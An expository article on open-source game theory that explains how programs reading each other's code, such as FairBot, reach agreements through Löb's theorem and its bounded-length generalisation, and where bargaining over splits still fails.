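# Programs that agree on a split or protocol by proving what the other will do

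## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic of self-reference

Open-source game theory studies games between computer programs that read each other's source code before acting. Each program can base its action on what it concludes from the other's code about how the other will behave, whereas a player in an ordinary game has to guess. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They apply it to human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

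Programs that can read each other's code might use that ability to reach agreements. Suppose two programs would both gain by using the same protocol, such as a format for exchanging data or a rule for dividing a profit, and several protocols would work. They could choose one by tossing a coin or taking the older proposal, but only if both used the same procedure, so they would first have to agree on a procedure. That prior agreement is a meta-agreement, and it has to be chosen in turn. People usually end this regress with custom or law, but two programs whose designers have never met have no such custom to rely on.

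Can a program stop the regress by proving facts about its counterpart? If so, how much must the two programs already have in common?

### A bargaining problem in numbers

A bargaining problem consists of the payoff pairs that two parties can reach together, called the feasible set, and the pair they receive if they fail to agree. For example, the parties might receive (0, 0) if they fail to agree, and their two best deals might be (2, 3) and (3, 2), with the first party's payoff written first. If they may also choose between deals by lottery, the feasible set is the whole triangle with corners at these three points.

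One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome dominates. Here it is the straight edge from (2, 3) to (3, 2), where the payoffs add up to 5. For any outcome below this edge, there is a point on the edge that both parties prefer, but they have exactly opposite preferences about which point on the edge to choose.

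In 1950, John Nash proposed a rule for stopping, the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the feasible point that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the no-agreement point. The product is 2 × 3 = 6 at either end of the edge and 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 at the midpoint, the highest on the edge, so the Nash solution is (2.5, 2.5). A fair coin toss between the two best deals gives this result on average.

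Nash derived his rule from axioms about what a reasonable solution should satisfy. Later theorists derived other rules from other axioms, and on lopsided problems the rules select different points, so the parties must also agree on a rule. If one program accepts only (2.5, 2.5) and the other accepts only (2, 3), they end up at (0, 0). A lottery doesn't resolve the disagreement. If it selects (3, 2) with probability λ and (2, 3) otherwise, the parties get 2 + λ and 3 − λ on average, so choosing λ raises the same dispute as choosing the deal.

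### Open-source games and program equilibrium

Most of the theory grew up around a simpler game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which there is one obviously good outcome and the difficulty is to reach it at all. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
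| **First player defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points instead of 2, and if the other player defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone), even though both players would earn 2 points instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

In the open-source version, each human player is a designer who submits a program, and the programs pick the actions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π ‖ π′) for the action that program π outputs when it receives the text of program π′. If the designers submit π₁ and π₂, the resulting actions are run(π₁ ‖ π₂) and run(π₂ ‖ π₁), and the designers receive the payoffs listed for that pair in the table. Every admissible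 program must halt on every admissible counterpart, or the outcome would be undefined. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by submitting a different program. It is thus a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, in which the strategies are programs rather than actions.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the concept and showed that it changes the verdict on the Prisoner's Dilemma. His program is very short:

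```
if my text is identical to the other program's text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both designers submit a program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other designer's program defects and the designer who switched gets at most 1. Neither designer gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game played only once. Howard and McAfee each described an equivalent program in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot, and Critch calls it IsMeBot. To make the comparison, the program needs access to its own text. If that access isn't guaranteed, the designer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code, as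 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

The weakness of this test is that it compares the programs' text. Critch considers a copy of the program with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. The comment doesn't affect what the program does, but the two files now differ, so both programs defect and each designer gets 1 instead of 2. The same thing happens if one version is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues discuss giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but they object that this takes the set of cooperators as given, so all the reasoning about whom to trust happens before the program runs.

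That objection matters even more for bargaining, because copy-matching can sustain many outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that the players can reach with some choice of (possibly random) strategies and that give each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1. If the first program cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are 1 + 2*q* − *p* and 1 + 2*p* − *q*. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 3/4, the designers receive 1.5 and 2.25. Both exceed 1, so some copy-matching program sustains this unequal split in equilibrium. Another sustains its mirror image, 2.25 and 1.5. But if one designer submits the program for the first split and the other submits the program for the second, the texts differ, so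 both programs punish and each designer gets 1.

This is the same regress as before. Duclaux and colleagues likewise point out that repeated games have many cooperative equilibria, and that someone still has to explain how the players coordinate on one of them. Copy-matching doesn't explain this, because two designers can use it only after they have agreed on a file, character for character, that already contains the deal.

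A better test would depend only on what the counterpart does, however its designer wrote it. A program could run its counterpart's code, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a fix in which each program has some small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Alternatively, a program can search for a proof of what its counterpart will do. FairBot, for instance, accepts if it finds a proof that its counterpart accepts. This removes the dependence on how the code is written, but Barasz and colleagues list bargaining among their open problems, because the natural analogues of such programs turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game without resolving it. How much further proofs can go depends on some facts about proof systems, several of which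 are counterintuitive.

### What a proof system can prove about itself

A program searches for proofs within a proof system, which is a set of axioms and rules. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the successor operation, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can check whether a given string is a proof. PA is about numbers, but it can express the behaviour of any program because arithmetic can describe every computable function. For example, "This program, on this input, outputs *cooperate*" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may be able to prove. Tennenholtz had to assume that the designers agree on a programming language. Critch and colleagues drop that assumption because a proof can concern programs in any language.

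A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, which is a weaker condition. If a program accepts only after finding a proof that the other program accepts, and the system is sound, then the other program does accept. The first program is therefore unexploitable, meaning that it never accepts while the other declines.

Since a proof is a string and a string can be coded as a number, PA can also express statements about proofs. One arithmetical sentence means that some number encodes a PA proof of *p*. Logicians write it as □*p* and read it "*p* is provable". Levine stresses that this sentence differs from the statement PA ⊢ *p*, which we make from outside PA to assert that a proof of *p* exists. The sentence □*p* is inside PA, which may use it as a premise, prove it, or fail to prove it.

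Write S for PA or a suitable stronger system, with □ meaning provability in S. Three facts, the derivability conditions, connect the outside view with the inside one:

- **D1.** If S proves *p*, then S proves □*p*. A finished proof is a finite object and checking it is a finite calculation, which S can reproduce.
- **D2.** S proves □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*). Place a proof of "if *p* then *q*" next to a proof of *p*, add one line, and you have a proof of *q*. S can verify that this always works.
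- **D3.** S proves □*p* → □□*p*. This is D1 as a theorem of S itself: S proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 to Hilbert and Bernays and D3 to Löb. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, observes that proving such conditions seems to require more than Robinson's arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, but PA is strong enough.

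These principles do not include □*p* → *p*, which says that if *p* is provable, then *p*. Anyone who believes that S is sound believes every instance of it, but S, if consistent, does not prove every instance.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem (1955) rules that out. It states that if S proves □*p* → *p*, then S proves *p*. So S proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*" only for sentences *p* that it proves anyway.

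Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It seems safe to say that if the conjecture is provable, then it is true. But if S could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem S would also prove the conjecture, even if the conjecture were false.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. By the diagonal lemma, for any property that S can express, there is a sentence that S proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. For the property "if it is provable, then *p*", the lemma gives a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *p*". *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) starts from the same L. If S proves □*p* → *p*, then S also proves each of the following lines.

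1. L ↔ (□L → *p*), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → *p*), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → *p*)), by D1 applied to line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → *p*), by D2 from line 3.
5. □(□L → *p*) → (□□L → □*p*), by D2 again.
6. □L → (□□L → □*p*), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → □□L, by D3.
8. □L → □*p*, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □*p* → *p*, by assumption.
10. □L → *p*, from lines 8 and 9.
11. L, because line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1.
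12. □L, by D1 applied to line 11.
13. *p*, from lines 10 and 12.

The argument up to line 8 holds for every sentence *p* and shows only that a proof of L would give a proof of *p*. Line 9 uses the assumption to get from "a proof of *p*" to "*p*". Line 10 is then exactly what L asserts, so S has proved L, and the rest follows. This is useful for two programs that each act on a proof about the other, because a premise that looks circular leads to an unconditional conclusion.

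*Intuitive cooperation*, a forum post, retells the theorem with people in place of formal systems. One commenter raised a good objection. He was confident that he would never tell anyone that 2 + 2 = 3, so he could truthfully say "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3", since a conditional with a false premise is true. It seemed unfair to conclude that he had therefore claimed that 2 + 2 = 3. A reply in the same thread explains how people differ from formal systems here. A person can contradict himself on one matter and remain reliable about sums. In classical logic a single contradiction entails every sentence, so guaranteeing that a formal system never proves 2 + 2 = 3 is equivalent to guaranteeing that it is consistent. The commenter had assumed that he knew he was consistent, but a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency.

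### Unprovable unprovability, and PA+n

If S is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in S, even when the sentence is as plainly false as 2 + 2 = 3. Suppose that S proves ¬□*q* ("*q* is not provable") for some sentence *q*. Then S also proves □*q* → *q*, because a conditional follows from the negation of its premise. By Löb's theorem S proves *q*, and by D1 it proves □*q*. S has now proved both □*q* and ¬□*q*, so it is inconsistent. If *q* is a contradiction, written ⊥, then ¬□⊥ states that S is consistent, and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's in this way.

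This is a practical obstacle for programs that act on proofs. Such a program has a default action, which it takes when its proof searches fail. Proving that it will take this action normally requires proving that a search fails, and hence that some sentence has no proof. If the search covers all proofs in PA, then PA cannot prove this. If the search has a limit on proof length, S can in principle prove it by checking that no string up to the limit is a proof of the sentence, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit.

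Barasz and colleagues give a small example using DefectBot, a program that ignores its input and always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects. But PA does not prove ¬□(DefectBot cooperates), the statement that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This is because PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent, and if it were, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates.

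Reasoning in a stronger system gets around this problem. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and in general PA+(*n*+1) is PA+*n* plus the axiom that PA+*n* is consistent. Anyone who accepts PA as sound has good reason to accept these axioms too. In the forum post's version of the story, a friend named Shady cannot testify to his own honesty, so the players turn to a second friend who can vouch for him.

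PA+1 can prove that PA does not prove DefectBot cooperates. As before, □ means provability in PA. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so by D1 it proves □(DefectBot defects). If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, the two proofs together would yield a proof of a contradiction, □⊥. The new axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥, so PA+1 proves ¬□(DefectBot cooperates). The same reasoning works for any sentence that PA refutes, so a program that searches for proofs in PA+1 can often establish that a counterpart's search in PA will fail. However, Löb's theorem also applies to PA+1. If PA+1 is consistent, it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA+1. Such proofs require PA+2, and no consistent PA+*n* proves its own consistency.

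## One proposal and two programs that each wait for a proof

Suppose programs A and B can each accept or decline a single proposed protocol, which takes effect only if both accept. Each program is a FairBot, which accepts if PA proves that the other program accepts and otherwise declines by default. Since each program waits for a proof about the other, it isn't obvious that they can ever agree.

Write *a* for the arithmetical sentence "A accepts" and *b* for "B accepts". The code of the two programs gives two equivalences, both of which PA proves:

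- *a* ↔ □*b*
- *b* ↔ □*a*

For now the searches cover every proof in PA, however long. A real program would never finish such a search if no proof existed. Barasz and colleagues therefore model the players as formulas of arithmetic rather than as running programs, and a player accepts if its formula is true. Critch later proved a version for programs with limited memory and time.

### How the circle closes

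PA proves each of these lines:

1. □*a* → *b* and □*b* → *a*, which are halves of the two equivalences.
2. (□*a* ∧ □*b*) → (*a* ∧ *b*), from line 1.
3. □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (□*a* ∧ □*b*), because adding a step to a proof of "*a* and *b*" gives a proof of either half.
4. □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (*a* ∧ *b*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. *a* ∧ *b*, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So PA proves *b*, which is what A was searching for, and A accepts. PA also proves *a*, so B accepts.

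If A and B were the same program, *a* and *b* would be the same sentence, and Löb's theorem would apply directly to □*a* → *a*. Barasz and colleagues call this a "tidy logical accident" and give the longer proof to avoid relying on it. That proof uses only line 1, which PA derives from the text of each program separately, so designers who have never met can write the programs in different languages. However, "accept" must mean the same thing in both programs, and each program needs an accurate copy of the other's code. Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial.

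*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises two practical objections to this approach: formal verification of arbitrary programs is undecidable, and it is brittle to trivial changes in syntax. Rice's theorem does rule out a procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But FairBot needs a proof only for the counterparts it accepts, and it declines the rest. It therefore also declines some programs that would have accepted, because PA doesn't prove that they would. The brittleness objection applies more to copy-matching than to FairBot, since an added comment doesn't affect line 1, although it may make the proof longer.

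### Why most people expect a stalemate

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what a FairBot with a large limit on proof length does against itself. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would decline.

The most common reason was that the proof seems to need infinitely many levels. To accept, A must prove that B accepts. That seems to require proving that B proves that A accepts, which seems to require proving that B proves that A proves that B accepts, and so on. No finite proof could contain all these levels. But a proof about a program doesn't have to retrace everything the program does. The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the infinite series with a single self-referential sentence, which here amounts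 to "if this sentence is provable, then both programs accept". PA proves that sentence in finitely many lines, and a few more lines show that both programs accept.

A's action depends on whether *b* is provable, and this rules out mutual refusal. Mutual refusal seems as stable as mutual acceptance because, if neither *a* nor *b* is provable, both searches fail and both programs decline. The two outcomes would be equally consistent if each program accepted whenever the other in fact accepted. The code would then give only *a* ↔ *b*, which holds whether both sentences are true or both are false.

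Substituting one equivalence into the other gives *a* ↔ □□*a*. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem about equations of this kind, in which the unknown sentence appears on the right only inside a □. By this theorem, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. One solution is 0 = 0, because PA proves both 0 = 0 and that 0 = 0 is provably provable. So *a* is equivalent to 0 = 0, and PA proves *a*. The false sentence 0 = 1 is not a solution. If it were, PA would prove that 0 = 1 is not provably provable, and would therefore prove its own consistency.

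Unlike a repeated game, this question has no simpler case to build on, but Löb's theorem applies without one. Some people look for a simpler case, find none, and wrongly conclude that the question is too hard for any short proof to settle.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot accepts only if PA proves that its counterpart accepts. So as long as PA is sound, no counterpart can exploit FairBot, even when FairBot accepts based on a circular argument.

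If the counterpart always halts, the argument doesn't need the proof system to be sound. In a forum post announcing their paper, Barasz and colleagues assume only that it is consistent. If a halting counterpart declined, its run would be a finite calculation, so PA would prove that it declined. PA would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that the counterpart accepts.

The agreement relies on one half of each equivalence, □*b* → *a* in A's case, which makes A accept whenever there is a proof of *b*. A's safety relies on the other half, *a* → □*b*, which stops A from accepting without such a proof.

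Safety also makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Vladimir Slepnev showed this for a close relative of FairBot in a 2012 draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*. When both programs cooperate, each designer gets 2 points. A designer can get the only higher payoff, 3 points, only by submitting a program that defects while the other cooperates. An unexploitable program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so neither designer can gain by switching.

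FairBot has a weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and earns 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and design another program, PrudentBot, to avoid it. The fault doesn't matter when the programs are choosing a protocol that both want, because neither gains by declining what the other has accepted.

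### The wording of the condition selects the outcome

Each program could instead accept unless PA proves that the other declines. Critch and colleagues call the limited-search form of this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It seems more lenient than FairBot because it accepts by default. If its proof system is sound, it never declines while its counterpart accepts.

Both programs decline. Their code gives ¬*a* ↔ □¬*b* and ¬*b* ↔ □¬*a*, which are the earlier equivalences with "declines" in place of "accepts". The same five lines now lead to ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*. Each program finds a proof that the other declines, so it declines. Critch and colleagues prove this for programs with large search limits.

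Löb's theorem applies equally to acceptance and refusal. If both programs search for a proof of the same outcome, and finding it causes each of them to do its part, that outcome happens. *AI cooperation in practice*, a wiki page by Cousin it, gives an example with a single program that reasons about itself. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1, and if it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0. With a large enough search limit, it returns 1, the number it tries first. The code otherwise treats 1, 2 and 3 alike.

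The outcome differs when A is a FairBot and B accepts unless PA proves that A declines. For A to accept, PA would have to prove that B accepts, and hence that B's search for a proof that A declines fails. If PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA, so A declines. For B to decline, PA would have to prove that A's search fails, which it can't do for the same reason, so B accepts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A would get 3 points and B would get 0. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for limited searches.

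Critch and colleagues also apply these results to institutions. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. After inspecting each other's policies and staff, they sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. Staff at both companies read it, conclude that the other company will cooperate, and follow their own policy, so the prediction comes true. The document isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. If companies cooperate only because they can't predict each other, disclosing their workings could let a prediction of refusal come true in the same way. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution about to become transparent should first consider changing its policy. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious and say that applying their theorems to governments and corporations would not be straightforward. A company's policy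 rarely determines its actions as exactly as code does, and the proof depends on that exactness.

### From a forum puzzle to a paper

Slepnev started this line of work in 2010 with *AI cooperation in practice*, a puzzle he posted on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it. It describes two programs that each search for a proof that both return the same value. Each program returns 1, meaning cooperate, if it finds a proof, and 0 otherwise. The puzzle formalised Eliezer Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, the known way to implement this strategy was to compare source code. Slepnev wanted it to work between programs as different as a human-made AI and an alien one. He had been studying the logic for four days and warned readers that his proof might be wrong.

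The proof again uses Löb's theorem. If the proof system proves that the two outputs are equal, both programs return 1, so the outputs are equal. By the theorem, the system then proves that they are equal, and both programs cooperate. Slepnev's two programs could use different proof systems.

Some commenters confused truth with provability. One argued that if both searches failed, both programs would return 0, so their outputs would be the same and they should have returned 1. But the outputs can be equal without the system proving it. For example, if the counterpart always returns 0, Slepnev's program also returns 0, and we can show from outside the system that the outputs are equal. If the system proved this, the program would return 1 and the outputs would differ, so a consistent system doesn't prove it.

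Barasz and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop in April 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They announced a preprint that June, and in the January 2014 version they credit Slepnev with the proof that two FairBots cooperate. FairBot's condition is simpler than the one in the 2010 puzzle because it concerns only what the counterpart does.

### A general offer, and where it fails

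The two programs can take different actions. A's code can choose Y if it can prove that B chooses X, and choose Z otherwise. In a sale, X might be delivering the goods, Y paying for them, and Z keeping the money. B's code then chooses X if it can prove that A chooses Y, and otherwise keeps the goods. If *a* now means "A chooses Y" and *b* means "B chooses X", the same five lines show that the sale goes through. The natural default for each party is the action it would take in a Nash equilibrium without the deal.

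This solves the problem of trust, because neither program does its part without a proof that the other will do the same, but the programs still have to settle on a deal. In the earlier bargaining problem, the best deals are (2, 3) and (3, 2), and failure gives (0, 0). If both programs offer (2, 3), they agree on it, although A would prefer (3, 2). If both offer (1, 1), they agree on that, although both would do better at (2.5, 2.5). Like copy-matching, conditional commitments of this kind can sustain many different divisions, as Lin and colleagues note, so the proofs can't narrow the choice among these deals.

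Now suppose A accepts only (3, 2) and B accepts only (2, 3). A does its part in (3, 2) only if PA proves that B does its part in (3, 2). But B's code allows only two actions, its part in (2, 3) and its default. PA proves this from the code, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that B does its part in (3, 2). A's search fails, and B's fails for the same reason. Both programs play their defaults and get 0, although either deal would have given each at least 2.

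Löb's theorem can't help here because line 1 is missing. A proof that A does its part in (3, 2) would not cause B to do anything, since B is searching for a proof about a different deal. Each program could test a list of deals in turn, but then they would also have to agree on the order.

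## The same agreement with a limited proof search

The FairBots in the last section could search through every proof in PA, but a real program has to stop at some length. If no proof up to that length shows that its counterpart accepts, it declines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that some readers objected to the infinitary methods behind the earlier results and worried that some of those results would not carry over to finite computations. In 2016 Critch showed that the agreement between two FairBots does carry over, using a new version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch later published this version in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) as a result about proof systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

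### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Let □ₖ*p* mean "*p* has a proof of at most *k* symbols". Suppose a FairBot with search budget *k* faces a copy of itself, and let *a* be the sentence "FairBot accepts". The program accepts if it finds a proof of *a* within its budget, so PA proves □ₖ*a* → *a*. Löb's theorem requires a stronger premise, □*a* → *a*, which means that any proof of *a*, however long, makes the program accept. A proof longer than *k* symbols doesn't make it accept, because the program never reaches it.

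We also can't simply replace □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem. Suppose the limit is 1,000 symbols. PA can prove, by checking every string of up to that length, that none is a proof of the false sentence 0 = 1. It can then prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 0 = 1", because the premise is false. If the modified theorem were true, PA would also prove 0 = 1.

For any fixed limit *k*, PA proves □ₖ*q* → *q* for every sentence *q*. If *q* has a proof within the limit, PA proves *q*. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, since there are only finitely many strings to check. So for a single limit the premise carries no information about *q*.

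For FairBot, PA can prove the premise for all values of *k* with one short proof, because the premise follows from the program's code, in which *k* is a parameter. For 0 = 1, PA has to check each limit separately, and the check gets longer as the limit rises. PA has no single proof for all limits, because such a proof would amount to proving PA's consistency. Critch's theorem is "parametric" because it requires one proof for all *k*.

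### What each step costs

The proof of Löb's theorem relied on the three derivability conditions. Each still holds when we count the symbols in a proof, but we must now account for the extra symbols it requires.

| | Without a limit | With proof lengths |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | If S proves *p*, then S proves □*p*. | If S proves *p* in ℓ symbols, then S proves "*p* has a proof of at most ℓ symbols" in at most *e*(ℓ) symbols. |
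| **D2** | S proves □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*). | A proof of *p* → *q* in *i* symbols and a proof of *p* in *j* symbols give a proof of *q* in *i* + *j* symbols plus the length of *q*. |
| **D3** | S proves □*p* → □□*p*. | S itself proves the D1 entry of this column. |

The function *e* is the proof-expansion function. Proving in S that a string of ℓ symbols is a valid proof requires writing out a check of the string, and *e*(ℓ) bounds how long that check can be. Duclaux and colleagues call the last entry bounded inner necessitation.

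Applying a general statement to a particular number also lengthens the proof. Suppose S proves a statement for all *k* in a single proof of *N* symbols. To get the statement for a particular *k*, S adds a few lines containing that number, which takes about lg *k* digits in binary, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. One million, for example, takes 20 digits. The proof for a particular *k* therefore has about *N* + *C* lg *k* symbols, where *C* is a constant that depends on the statement.

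### The theorem

Let *p*(*k*) be a formula whose only free variable is *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that sets the length limit for each *k*. Critch's theorem makes two assumptions:

- S proves, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*).
- *f*(*k*) grows faster than *e*(*C* lg *k*) for every constant *C*.

It follows that there is a number *k̂* such that S proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* > *k̂*.

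The growth condition is needed because the argument includes written-out checks of proofs slightly longer than a multiple of lg *k*, and the result has to fit within *f*(*k*) symbols. If the length of a check is proportional to the length of the proof, so that *e*(ℓ) is a constant times ℓ, then *f*(*k*) = (lg *k*)² grows fast enough. If *e* is a polynomial, then *e*(*C* lg *k*) is a polynomial in lg *k*, and *f*(*k*) = *k* outgrows it. But if checking a proof of length ℓ took 2^ℓ symbols, then *e*(*C* lg *k*) would be *k* to the power *C*, which *f*(*k*) = *k* doesn't outgrow. So the theorem applies to a FairBot with budget *k* only if the proof system can describe its own proofs efficiently enough.

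### The proof

The original proof of Löb's theorem used a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *p*". Critch's proof needs such a sentence for every *k*, each including a limit *g*(*k*) on proof length. This limit has to grow faster than lg *k*, but slowly enough that *e*(*g*(*k*)) grows more slowly than *f*(*k*). If checking effort grows linearly and *f*(*k*) = (lg *k*)², we can take *g*(*k*) = (lg *k*)^1.5.

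In the lines below, *m* stands for *g*(*k*), *r* for *e*(*m*) and *n* for *f*(*k*). S proves each line for all *k*, or for all sufficiently large *k* where stated.

1. L(*k*) ↔ (□ₘL(*k*) → *p*(*k*)). This is the parametric diagonal lemma, which supplies one formula L(*k*) and one proof of the equivalence for all *k*.
2. L(*k*) → (□ₘL(*k*) → *p*(*k*)), which is half of line 1.
3. □ₛ(L(*k*) → (□ₘL(*k*) → *p*(*k*))), where *s* is about *C* lg *k*. Line 2 has a single proof of fixed length for all *k*, and filling in a particular *k* adds a multiple of lg *k*.
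4. □ₘL(*k*) → □ᵣ□ₘL(*k*), by the bounded form of D3. If L(*k*) has a proof of *m* symbols, S can prove that it does in *r* symbols.
5. □ₘL(*k*) → □ₜ*p*(*k*), where *t* is *m* + *r* plus a multiple of lg *k*. This uses the bounded form of D2 twice, to join the proof of L(*k*), the check from line 4 and the proof from line 3.
6. □ₘL(*k*) → □ₙ*p*(*k*) for large *k*, because *f* was chosen so that *n* eventually exceeds *t*.
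7. □ₙ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), by assumption.
8. □ₘL(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for large *k*, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L(*k*) for large *k*, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □ₘL(*k*) for large *k*. S has now proved line 9 in a single proof of fixed length, so each instance costs only a multiple of lg *k* more, and *m* eventually exceeds that.
11. *p*(*k*) for large *k*, from lines 8 and 10.

The logic is the same as in the unbounded proof, but lines 6 and 10 now also limit proof lengths, and these limits determine the threshold *k̂*. In line 6, *g* must be small enough that the combined proof stays within *f*(*k*) symbols, while in line 10 it must be large enough that L(*k*) has a proof within the limit stated in L(*k*). The growth condition on *f* allows us to choose a *g* that satisfies both.

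For a FairBot facing its copy, *p*(*k*) is "FairBot with budget *k* accepts" and *f*(*k*) is *k*, so line 7 follows directly from the program's code. For two FairBots written by different designers, *p*(*k*) is "both programs accept", and we can take *f*(*k*) = *k*/2. If a proof that both accept has at most *k*/2 symbols, the other half of the budget is left for the few lines that derive "A accepts" or "B accepts" from it, so each program finds the proof it needs.

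The length of the proof that both programs accept is a constant plus a multiple of lg *k*. Doubling the budget from *k* to 2*k* symbols therefore lengthens the proof by only a constant number of symbols, so the proof fits within the budget once *k* is large enough.

### Counterparts with long source code

So far, the programs' code gets longer only because they contain larger values of *k*, but in general a counterpart's code can be any length. To prove that a particular program accepts, a proof has to identify that program. If the program's code is 10,000 symbols long, a proof limited to 5,000 symbols may not have room even for the statement to be proved.

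Critch therefore gives each program a base budget *k* plus an allowance G(ℓ), which increases with the length ℓ of the counterpart's code. A program is G-fair if S proves, for every *k* and every counterpart, that the program accepts whenever there is a proof of at most *k* + G(ℓ) symbols that the counterpart accepts it. The definition doesn't require a program to refuse when no such proof exists, so CooperateBot is G-fair even though anyone can exploit it. A FairBot with this budget is G-fair and unexploitable.

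The theorem on robust cooperation assumes that G(ℓ) exceeds 6*f*(2^ℓ) for an *f* that satisfies the growth condition. For any two G-fair programs, there is then a threshold such that they accept each other whenever both base budgets, which may differ, exceed it.

The term 2^ℓ accounts for the base budget written in a program's code. A program whose code contains a base budget *n* needs about lg *n* symbols to write that number, so the length ℓ of its code is at least about lg *n*, and 2^ℓ is at least about *n*. An allowance based on *f*(2^ℓ) is therefore large enough for any base budget that the counterpart's code could contain. Because *f* can grow very slowly, it largely cancels the exponential.

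Suppose the effort of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, so that *f*(*k*) = (lg *k*)² is allowed. Then *f*(2^ℓ) = ℓ², and G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². For a counterpart with 10,000 symbols of code, that is more than 6 × 10,000² = 600 million symbols on top of the base budget. For one with 20,000 symbols, it is more than 2.4 billion. The allowance for the 10,000-symbol counterpart is more than 60,000 times the size of the input, though Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* describes it as "a small term adjusting for the size of its input". The condition is sufficient for agreement, but Critch doesn't claim it is necessary, so smaller allowances may also work.

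These figures measure the length of the proofs, not the time needed to find them. A computer can check a proof of 600 million symbols, but it can't go through every string of that length, since even an alphabet of two symbols gives 2^600,000,000 of them. A program could save time by trying only promising strings, but then it might miss a proof that exists, and its code would no longer guarantee that it accepts whenever there is a proof within the limit. Line 7 fails without that guarantee, so the argument no longer shows that the programs will agree.

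### Could the threshold be infinite?

The theorem guarantees agreement only above a threshold. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it implies anything about programs that run on real computers, because the threshold might be a "non-standard" number.

The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true in other structures, called non-standard models. These contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than every ordinary number. No set of axioms of this kind can exclude such models. Since PA codes proofs as numbers, a non-standard model also contains objects that satisfy PA's definition of a proof but would be infinitely long if written out.

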